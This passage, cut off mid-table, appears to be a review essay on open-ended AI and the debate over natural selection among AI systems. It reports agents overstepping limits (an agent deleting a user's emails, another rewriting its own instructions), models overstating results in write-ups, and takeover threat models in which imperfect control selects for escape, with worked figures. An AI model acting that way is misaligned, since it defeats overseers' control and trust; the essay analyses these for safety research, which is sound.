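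Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, blame such failures on deception, meaning that the steps towards a goal often do not resemble the goal. Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it finishes to the exit, measured in a straight line. One dead end stops two metres from the exit, while the real route begins by leading 12 metres away. Selection then favours robots that get stuck in the dead end and discards any that set off along the real route. Novelty search instead scores each robot by how far it finishes from where earlier robots finished. Once many robots have visited the dead end, those that finish there score low, and robots that go somewhere new leave more offspring. Some eventually reach the exit, even though they were never scored on getting closer to it.

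In tests on mazes and two-legged walking, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than selection for the goal. People still guided the search by deciding which differences between robots counted as novelty. Stanley and colleagues admit that such searches stop producing anything interesting within days, since a maze has only so many places to go. Natural evolution doesn't stall this way because its solutions create new problems and opportunities, as when trees, one solution to the problem of survival, made giraffes possible.

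The case against objectives is convincing for deceptive problems but less convincing as a general account of how to build AI. Today's leading models were first trained on a fixed objective, predicting the next word of a text. Stanley could fairly reply that human writing records centuries of open-ended discovery, so these models started from stepping stones that people had already found.

Only a few sentences of the 2017 essay are about safety. Stanley and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to work out what encourages good values to evolve than to define those values mathematically. Researchers might build "an artificial world in which gentle cooperation naturally flourishes". After all, they add, open-endedness produced human values. Two years later, Jeff Clune, a frequent collaborator of Stanley and Lehman, pointed out that it also produced human cruelty.

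### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed an algorithm that would produce general AI largely by itself. It would learn three things that engineers usually design by hand:

- The architecture of the neural network.
- The learning algorithm that trains it.
- The environments in which it learns.

Clune, who has published at artificial life conferences, thought the third would be the hardest. One of his ideas was to reward the algorithm for creating worlds that are neither too easy nor too hard, and in which experience of earlier worlds helps an agent learn faster.

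Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms differs somewhat from open-endedness. An AI-generating algorithm could have a fixed target, such as passing the Turing test, and stop when it succeeded. An algorithm that composed new kinds of music forever would be open-ended without producing general AI. Clune also objected to people calling his proposal evolutionary, because it could use other search methods.

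He worried most about a runaway process that begins without warning. A researcher might combine the right ingredients with an amount of computing power that had previously achieved little, and realise only afterwards that the process had started. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

Clune's second worry was that a researcher who copied the competitive conditions of life on Earth might get an AI that was violent, jealous and deceptive, because those traits helped it win in its simulated world. Some organisations would have reason to use such competition anyway if it were the fastest route to general AI, or if people believed it was. He also expected the resulting systems to be harder to understand than ones people had built piece by piece. He added that a process modelled on evolution might cause enormous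 suffering among simulated creatures, an ethical problem that safety research alone would not solve.

Clune concluded that this research was "more dangerous" than the usual approach, yet urged more people to do it. He thought that technology does more good than harm, that society should know about the risks, and that people would pursue the fastest path to AI anyway. The last reason fits poorly with the rest of his paper, where he says very few scientists were working on the approach and asks for a substantial shift of investment towards it. If the approach was neglected, his advocacy could affect how soon it arrived.

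Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, responded in the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises work in the field. Shah thought Clune's proposal closely resembled mesa-optimisation, a problem in which training produces a system that itself pursues goals, possibly the wrong ones. Safety researchers feared this would happen by accident, whereas Clune intended to produce such a system. The paper called for work with safety researchers, but Shah regretted that it offered no ideas for reducing the risks.

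### Creativity against control

Clune's next paper on the subject, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), partly answered that complaint. It brought the problem to the ALife community's annual conference and distinguished between what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue.

In ordinary machine learning, what the experimenter wants and what the system is rewarded for are usually close. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the experimenter chooses rewards by guessing which conditions will eventually produce something worthwhile. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that biological evolution had been meant to create beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, not intelligence itself. The humans it produced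 pursued food and sex, which had served reproduction in the past, and then invented birth control. The experimenter is therefore like an economic regulator, who can change the incentives but does not choose the products.

They see something good in this looseness. Much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's incentives. Safety researchers, by contrast, usually try to keep an AI's goals matched to the ones its designers specified. But the example looks good mainly because we judge it from the humans' point of view. When people are the designers instead of evolution, an AI that stops serving its incentives might also lose any concern for people.

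Examples from breeding and ecology support both sides of the debate. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. Ecoffet and colleagues take the failures as a reason for humility. Breeders kept choosing which dogs and foxes reproduced, whereas the bees and toads spread without such selection, a difference that matters for AI.

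Their research proposals include:

- Copying a search partway through, running the copies with different random numbers and measuring how far their results diverge.
- Training a controller to choose the rewards that will lead a search towards a precisely stated goal.
- Developing automatic ways to interpret neural networks whose designs no human has seen before.
- Using models of human preferences to guide a search, since people cannot inspect every candidate themselves.
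- Changing the physics of a simulated world to test whether agents still behave safely outside the conditions they evolved in.
- Searching for useful candidates without ever running a dangerous one. A simple version would collect as many new robot behaviours as possible without a single crash into a wall.

The last proposal comes closest to the central difficulty, because it requires recognising a dangerous candidate before trying it, even though the search is for things nobody has seen. A dangerous scientific discovery is harder to define than a crash into a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations" and leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension between creativity and control.

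### A definition that depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) brought the subject to a larger audience. Hughes, Dennis and six colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, presented it at ICML, a major machine learning conference, so the paper comes from outside the ALife community, though it draws on that community's work.

Their definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artefact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artefacts. The sequence is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there is always a less predictable artefact further ahead:

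$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict what comes later:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over any randomness. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets both conditions.

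Three sequences illustrate the definition. The first is white noise, a series of fair coin flips, and the second alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. The third is a growing body of proofs, each of which uses every idea from the earlier ones and adds one new idea. For the first two sequences, the error is the chance of a wrong guess. For the proofs, it is the number of ideas the reader has not met before, so $\ell(t,T)=T-t$.

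| Sequence | Error on item 10 after seeing 4 | Error on item 20 after seeing 4 | Error on item 20 after seeing 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proofs | 6 | 16 | 12 |

Only the proofs are both novel, because they get harder to predict further ahead, and learnable, because reading more of them makes later ones easier to predict. The coin flips are equally uncertain however far ahead the observer looks. Hughes and colleagues count noise as learnable while an observer is still working out the odds, but after that it offers nothing new. They also describe the opposite failure, a television that keeps switching to a new and unrelated kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next.

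Whether a sequence is open-ended can depend on the observer. If a reader can remember only eight ideas, the error on item 20 stays at 12 no matter how many more proofs they study. The sequence stops being open-ended for that reader, but not for a machine with a larger memory. The definition also requires harder artefacts to keep appearing forever, which nobody could confirm by watching, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended for a limited period. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, was open-ended for about a month of training.

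Hughes and colleagues also count AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts but that they could learn from. Yet AlphaGo has a fixed goal, to win at Go. Under their definition, a system can be open-ended and still pursue one objective, which undermines the argument that open-ended systems have no goal for safety researchers to align. That argument applies to novelty search, but not to every system that meets their definition.

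### Why superhuman AI might have to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues defined artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Human societies advance through open-ended invention, so a system that surpassed them would have to be capable of it too. They argued that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot be open-ended for an observer able to learn everything in that data, because the observer would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They expected gains from adding more human data to level off soon. They proposed letting models generate hypotheses, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

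The first step works if inventing new things indefinitely is one of the tasks. Otherwise, a machine could answer every question better than any person and still do nothing until someone asked one. It would be superhuman in an ordinary sense, but the open-endedness would come from the people who think of the questions.

The choice of observer raises more problems for the claim that open-endedness is essential to superhuman intelligence. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, especially for safety, but they accept that a superhuman system might produce work that people cannot learn to understand. Such a system would no longer be open-ended for humans but would be no less intelligent, so open-endedness for humans cannot be essential to superhuman intelligence. The claim is more plausible for some other observer, perhaps the system itself, but open-endedness for that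 observer gives people much less assurance about what the system will do.

This also affects the safety section of their paper, which covers five problems:

1. An open-ended system that acts in the world may cause harm while exploring, exploit its reward or pursue the wrong goal.
2. People may be unable to understand its creations well enough to supervise it.
3. They may be unable to guide it, because it often has no clear objective to adjust and is unpredictable by design.
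4. Institutions may adapt too slowly to what it produces.
5. Several systems that are safe separately may interact badly.

Hughes and colleagues suggest building systems that explain their discoveries, automating the interpretation of how those systems work, and using human feedback to steer the search. They argue that this work serves progress as well as safety, since a system is no longer open-ended for observers who can't follow what it produces. Developers therefore have an incentive to keep results understandable where people need to understand them. But a company may be content with a drug or a trading strategy that works for reasons nobody can follow. The system that produced it would no longer count as open-ended under the definition, but it would still have customers.

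### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took a firmer line, also at ICML. They work mainly at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and are likewise outsiders to artificial life. They adopt the definition from Hughes and colleagues and say that their main practical concern is AI agents built on language models. They list seven risks:

| Risk | Reason |
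|---|---|
| Unpredictability | A system that keeps producing novelty will produce things nobody foresaw. |
| Loss of control | Guidance that once worked may fail as the system and its surroundings change. |
| Misalignment | Values emerge from the whole process and may drift. |
| Poor traceability | Small changes have large later effects, so researchers struggle to repeat or explain a result. |
| Wasted resources | FunSearch, which evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins. |
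| Social harm | Discoveries may outpace institutions, mislead people or leave nobody clearly responsible. |
| Trade-offs | Developers cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together. |

Their formal argument is that a safety test can expire. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm an observer expects from artefact $A$, judging at time $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm that is acceptable. A test fails over time if there are a nearer artefact $A_{t'}$ and a later one $A_{t^*}$ such that

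$$R_t(A_{t'})\leq\epsilon\quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

This is a useful way to state the problem, but open-endedness alone does not make a system dangerous. Novelty makes later artefacts harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. An endless supply of surprising music, for example, could remain safe. To conclude that a system is dangerous, one also has to know what it can make and what it can affect.

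The evidence from real systems is suggestive. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, that began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask first, but it lost that instruction when it compressed its memory. Another OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and its owner noticed only two weeks later. The first incident was a memory failure in an assistant doing an ordinary task, and that failure would have been dangerous without any search for novelty. The second fits the argument better, because testing the agent on the first day would not have covered the instructions it was following two weeks later.

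Sheth and colleagues propose four groups of remedies:

- Oversight, in which cheap monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to people or more capable systems.
- Constraints, such as keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, or limiting how much more complex each artefact may be than the last.
- Adaptive alignment, which updates the system's training on human values as its abilities change.
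- Continuous evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the whole process fail.

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that most of these are directions for research, not tested methods. The limit on complexity is among the easiest to put into practice, and it would give people time to understand each step. But if each artefact can differ from the previous one by one unit, the thousandth can be almost a thousand units from the first. Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the main system and might themselves be open-ended, in which case someone would have to keep the overseers safe too.

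They argue against the hope that cooperation will emerge without outside control. Agents that coordinate in a controlled experiment may not do so over long periods in a less restricted setting, they say, and may coordinate on something harmful. This is a good objection to the idea of a gentle artificial world that Stanley and colleagues proposed, since no one has shown that values that evolved there would survive outside it.

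Sheth and colleagues are less clear about what should wait for safety. Their paper's subtitle refers to deployment, but its position statement says that people must address the risks "before further development". Later, they write that their position is "not that OE development should be broadly constrained". The narrower demand, to make systems safe before deploying them, is easier to defend. Researchers can only study many of these problems by building open-ended systems, preferably small and isolated ones, whereas an agent with access to real accounts can do damage while researchers are still learning.

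### Mathematics and a missing training method

In 2017, Stanley and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that started with a few axioms could keep producing interesting and surprising proofs. The AI proofs of late 2026 in theoretical computer science and optimisation surprised experts. People could also learn from at least some of them, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved the proof they received.

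Even so, a few famous results cannot establish open-endedness, which is a property of an entire sequence of results. People had also posed these problems long before, so solving them is little evidence that AI can keep finding worthwhile problems of its own. The results also don't refute the argument that a model trained on fixed data must eventually stop being novel. That argument assumes an observer who can learn everything in the data, which no mathematician can do. A model could keep surprising every mathematician and still not be open-ended for this imaginary observer. The formal limit is therefore little help in predicting what such a model might discover, or how dangerous the discovery might be.

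The research group Epoch AI tested something closer to Clune's proposal in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

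This does not show that the models lack open-endedness either. Hughes and colleagues note that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage", meaning that an open-ended system can miss parts of the space it explores. They give the example of AlphaGo-style systems, which other programs beat using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system could likewise miss one particular training method and still make an endless series of other discoveries.

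Epoch's result matters more for the practical claim that only a few steps remain before AI can keep improving itself. Inventing learning algorithms is the second part of Clune's plan, and two highly capable models fell far short of people on this task. But this was one task, and more capable models have appeared since. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. That is a problem for any plan in which systems explain their discoveries to human overseers, because overseers who cannot check every discovery will have to rely partly on those explanations.

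## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

Clune worried that a researcher might start a dangerous evolutionary process inside a simulated world. In 2023, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that ordinary competition between companies could start such a process in the real world. Philosophers and biologists replied to his argument, and in 2026 the dispute reached *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

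Luc Steels is the only main participant with long ties to artificial life. He wrote for the first volume of the journal *Artificial Life* and was a contact for Ray's network experiment. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are philosophers, and Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

In slides for a course on machine learning safety, Hendrycks (2024) gives the argument in three steps:

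1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It does not require selfish intent, and Tierra's parasites, for example, had none.

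Suppose two firms use AI agents to run their advertising. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things, so it tends to win more business. Other firms copy it, and the first firm has to follow or lose customers. The market fills with lawbreaking agents, though nobody intended this. One careful developer cannot prevent it, because that developer's agents lose business to the others.

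Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet all three Darwinian conditions: AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. This is easy to accept, but the inference that selection will make AI systems selfish is weak, because selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, and selfish behaviour does that only in some circumstances. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce altruism between relatives, or between partners who can return favours, but he doubts that either kind would protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are. Boudry and Friederich base their reply on the possibility that people will go on choosing the systems that serve them well.

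### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

*The Selfish Machine*, their 2025 paper, treats the three conditions as a bare minimum. A population can meet them and still have little in common with evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith called Darwinian spaces, which places populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. These are the ones on which they think AI differs most:

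| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors, at most about one per ten billion DNA letters per generation, and the mixing of genes | Unclear: copying errors or deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Developers borrow ideas from any lineage |
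| Foresight | None | Engineers can partly predict what a change will do |

Godfrey-Smith's other dimensions include whether small changes usually have small effects on success, and whether an individual succeeds because of its own characteristics or by luck. Many real cases differ greatly from the typical one. For example, empires grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses reproduce without varying.

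A process can be less typically Darwinian without being less dangerous. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance directly to unrelated bacteria, which makes their evolution less typical on the inheritance dimension and helps resistance spread quickly. Large redesigns could likewise make AI change faster. So most of the table gives little reassurance. Foresight is more reassuring, because people who can predict what a change will do can steer away from results they dislike.

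Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication. In an article for Human Progress, Boudry says that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard. Dogs seldom attack people because breeders do not let aggressive dogs reproduce. Similarly, companies, regulators and customers favour helpful, obedient AI systems. Boudry and Friederich also compare AI development to aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that even ruthless market competition is not blind selection.

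They do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if advanced AI systems went feral and reproduced without supervision. Boudry finds evolution a more credible route to dangerous AI than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

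### A market that selected for wrong answers

A market can select for something nobody wants even when people write its rules. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every agent, and the agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The researchers set up two markets:

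- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote cost one unit.

When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it. To make the replacement, they had the model write a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules, their balances or whether their answers were right.

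In the accuracy market, an agent that is wrong with probability $q$ earns $100-500q$ a round on average, so it must get at least 80% of its answers right to break even. Average accuracy in this market rose from 37% to 94%. In the token market, an agent that writes 309 tokens a round, the starting average, loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. Output fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the market did not penalise correct answers. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also made the answers less accurate. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent.

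Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could have been due to chance, so rewriting the prompts does not explain the collapse. Selection changed a trait that had no price, without any agent scheming or knowing that it was in a market.

This result counts against the idea that human-made rules are enough to make selection favor the traits people want. It is weaker support for Hendrycks, because the agents became careless, not selfish. Real customers would also soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result would be more worrying for a trait that customers could not easily check.

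### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in PNAS on 20 April 2026. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had written a standard work on major evolutionary transitions, and Müller studies how viruses evolve. Their abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They expected such systems to emerge soon and distinguished two ways this could happen.

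In a breeder scenario, humans decide which AI systems reproduce and set the criteria for selection. Developers already work this way when they generate many versions of a prompt or model, test them and keep the best. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves and compete, and no human controls which ones persist. Tierra is a confined example. The three argue that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple programs.

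The PNAS paper argues that some current methods are moving from the breeder scenario towards the second scenario. Its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people still choose the coding tests that largely decide which of the system's agents have offspring. Boudry is right, so the system fits the PNAS paper's own definition of a breeder scenario.

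*AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from KVAB, Steels's academy in Flanders, describes a more plausible route. AI agents have begun to manage bank accounts and buy goods. They can also copy themselves, launch the copies on the internet and produce variants, whose survival depends on how useful people find them or how efficiently they work. People would still do some of the selecting after losing control of the copying. The two scenarios can therefore overlap, which makes it harder to tell when one has become the other.

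### Danger without human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at every kind of thinking. The PNAS paper calls AGI an arbitrary threshold and suggests a different milestone, the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity. The rabies virus shows why AI might be dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence. The virus has five genes and no brain, but it can make an animal aggressive, and the animal's bite spreads the virus to a new host.

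The rabies virus gives good reason to think that a machine could manipulate people without outwitting them, but it does not show that such a machine could displace them. The virus has never come close to wiping out mammals, and it can manipulate them because it evolved in their bodies over a very long time.

The larger claim relies on two further arguments, both made in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The first is that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert what people need to survive. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), on Arend Hintze's evolving replicators, similarly warns that they would become a species of their own and that species compete for resources. The second is that evolvable AI could evolve quickly, because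 it could pass on what it had learned and improve its own design, as Farmer and Belin's giraffe did.

Szathmáry concludes that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" in a new major transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years. The argument from resources supports Szathmáry's conclusion only if the replicators keep growing, since a program that stops at a few thousand stolen machines takes very little from anyone. The argument from speed is sounder, although a system that redesigns itself with foresight is also further from the blind evolution that the paper's biological examples rely on.

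### Why imperfect control selects for escape

The most useful argument in the PNAS paper is that any control over the reproduction of evolving AI systems will select most strongly for the ability to get round that control, unless the control is perfect. The three compare this to an antibiotic, which kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply.

A simple calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 1% of a population of self-copying programs can evade control, and these evaders copy themselves 10% faster per generation than the rest. If $p_n$ is their share of the population after $n$ generations, then

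$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.1^{\,n}.$$

They make up half the population when the right-hand side equals 1, which happens when

$$n=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1}\approx 48.$$

The evaders make up only 9% of the population after 24 generations, but 99% by generation 96.

Now suppose people find and delete a fraction $r$ of the evaders in each generation before they can copy themselves. The factor 1.1 becomes $1.1(1-r)$:

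| Evaders removed each generation | Factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | They reach half the population after about 48 generations |
| 5% | 1.045 | They reach half after about 104 generations |
| 9.1% | 1.00 | They stay at 1% |
| 50% | 0.55 | They fall below one in a million after 16 generations |
| 90% | 0.11 | They fall below one in a million after 5 generations |

Controls that remove just over a tenth of the evaders are more than enough to defeat this variant, because their advantage was small to begin with.

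But the removal rate can itself evolve. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of ordinary evaders, but one program in a million has a change they never notice. That program's descendants still grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation and reach half the population after about 145 generations. They also leave ten times as many copies as the evaders that inspectors usually catch. In this sense, imperfect control selects most strongly for escape, and deleting nearly all the evaders might only delay them.

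Imperfect control would keep working if no undetectable variant ever arose, because selection can only favour variants that exist. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, although the virus had many opportunities to evolve resistance to the vaccine. The PNAS paper is right that imperfect control favours variants that evade it, but goes too far when it calls such control "bound to undermine its own efficiency", in a passage Boudry quotes.

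A change that takes 48 generations is more alarming if the generations are short. It would take 24 years if a generation is the six months between two releases of a company's model, but only two days if a generation is a program copying itself every hour.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring even where humans do the breeding. Farmers selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or stalk size, none of which affected the farmers' ability to control breeding. AI developers, however, select for cognitive capacity, and people can control animals because they have more of it.

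Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far surpass any grandmaster without having become harder to control. But their skill is useless outside chess. A general-purpose model that gets better at understanding people and computers may also get better at deceiving people and breaking into computers, so the chess example does not answer the objection.

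The contrast with farming is also overstated. Breeders chose tame animals too, which made their descendants easier to control, and AI companies select for obedience as well as intelligence. More capable models have not always behaved worse. When Anthropic simulated its Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took the severely harmful action far less often than Mythos 5 did. The PNAS paper identifies a real conflict between selecting for intelligence and selecting for obedience, but it does not show that selection for intelligence must outweigh selection for obedience.

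The three also object that Boudry and Friederich presume central control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. A company may breed a model for docility, but a social media platform may then breed it for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through separate and often unconscious decisions. Dogs developed in many directions because people's tastes differed, and he argues that such differences make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. If a platform selects for addictive AI, the harm comes from the pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes.

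This reply gives up part of the original argument. *The Selfish Machine* presented domestication as reassuring because people with foresight guide it, but breeders who select unconsciously lack that foresight. A criminal who breeds programs to evade security filters has foresight but still produces what everyone else fears. Boudry is right that none of this is blind evolution, though the distinction is more important for the theory than for the victims.

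Boudry also argues that deception lowers a model's fitness, since AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases. But companies can only select against deception that they notice, just as Ofria's test removed only the fast replication that it could detect. Retraining may well remove a good deal of dishonesty, but it is still the kind of imperfect control that the PNAS paper warns about.

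### The July 2026 exchange

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be a serious threat, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. They responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry then answered on his own website in *What Does AI Want?*

They differed first over how to act under uncertainty. The reply cites the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, saying that if society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects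 that this ignores the harm of going without a technology. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power.

Boudry's objection succeeds against the stronger version of the precautionary principle, which could justify banning almost anything that one pessimistic expert fears, but not against the Rio wording, which already requires measures to be cost-effective. The disagreement makes little practical difference because he supports the paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Society would lose far less from such a ban than from giving up nuclear power.

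The reply also appeals to the "intuition" that its authors share with Hendrycks. This adds little, since they had read Hendrycks and cite him.

Müller and colleagues make a better point about testing. They argue that as AI systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 10,000 uses. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal nothing is

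$$0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.90,$$

yet a million uses would produce about 100 disasters. Boudry concedes that such testing carries risks but points out that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. The precedent is weak. A dog that turns vicious bites a few people, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy at once. Dogs also cannot recognise that someone is testing them, as some AI models can.

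The two sides mean different things by deception. Boudry holds that a deceiver must have something at stake. A moth whose wings mimic another creature has no intentions, but its genes spread if the disguise works. He says a deployed language model only appears to deceive, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. The reply is less concerned with why a model deceives, and argues that deception gives the model leverage over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation.

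On this point, Müller and colleagues have the better case. A person who hands over a password loses control of the password whether or not the model had a stake in getting it. Boudry's claim about future copies is also doubtful, because companies keep and build on the models that customers prefer. If hiding its mistakes makes a model more popular with customers, deception does help its lineage.

### How close is a feral AI?

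The reply cites two studies as evidence that the threat is near. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, language models broke into computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but say the abilities allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

The evidence shows that one obstacle has been overcome, but a program that only makes exact copies of itself does not evolve. Its copies would also have to survive and keep reproducing on machines whose owners want to remove them. The studies show that an ecosystem scenario is possible sooner than many people expected, but not that one has begun.

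The PNAS paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry found the analogy with COVID-19 misleading because the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas every AI system has been domesticated from the start. The reply says that he misread the analogy, which was meant to point out that people knew all conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have restricted them by regulation.

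Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and notes that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He is right that the claim in the reply is too strong. The analogy now supports regulation only on the ground that people should act on dangers they can foresee.

But his own version has a more important weakness, which is that he assumes dangerous abilities have to evolve in the wild, as they did in the coronavirus. Engineers have already given AI models the ability to write software and break into computers, so selection would only have to favour the variants that use these abilities to spread.

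Boudry writes that selfishness would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to emerge. Results from Tierra suggest that simple exploitation can emerge in far fewer generations. With some 600 ancestors filling Tierra's memory, one round of copying took about 500,000 instructions, and parasites typically appeared within roughly ten rounds. A parasite that arises from a single flipped bit is much simpler than a drive for dominance, but it can still take resources from others.

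Even if some AI systems did go feral, Boudry expects people to contain them. He calls computer viruses and worms "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software", which has been running since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation. Some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but antivirus companies still catch up with them. He also expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral systems.

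This record is encouraging about programs that copy themselves, but it is weak evidence about programs that evolve. Computer viruses still depend on human programmers for new tricks, as they did when Farmer and Belin wrote, and those that rewrite their own code mainly change their appearance. In forty years, defenders have therefore never faced viruses that find new tricks themselves, let alone as fast as they copy. Defenders with capable AI of their own might still win against such programs.

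### From scenarios to measurable thresholds

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who work in medical research in India, joined the exchange on 10 July. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say that regulators cannot enforce it as it stands. They want regulators to ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose checking for five properties. Three systems already described show how the check would work:

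| Property | Tierra's programs | Pilgrim and colleagues' market agents | OpenClaw agent that added to its own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
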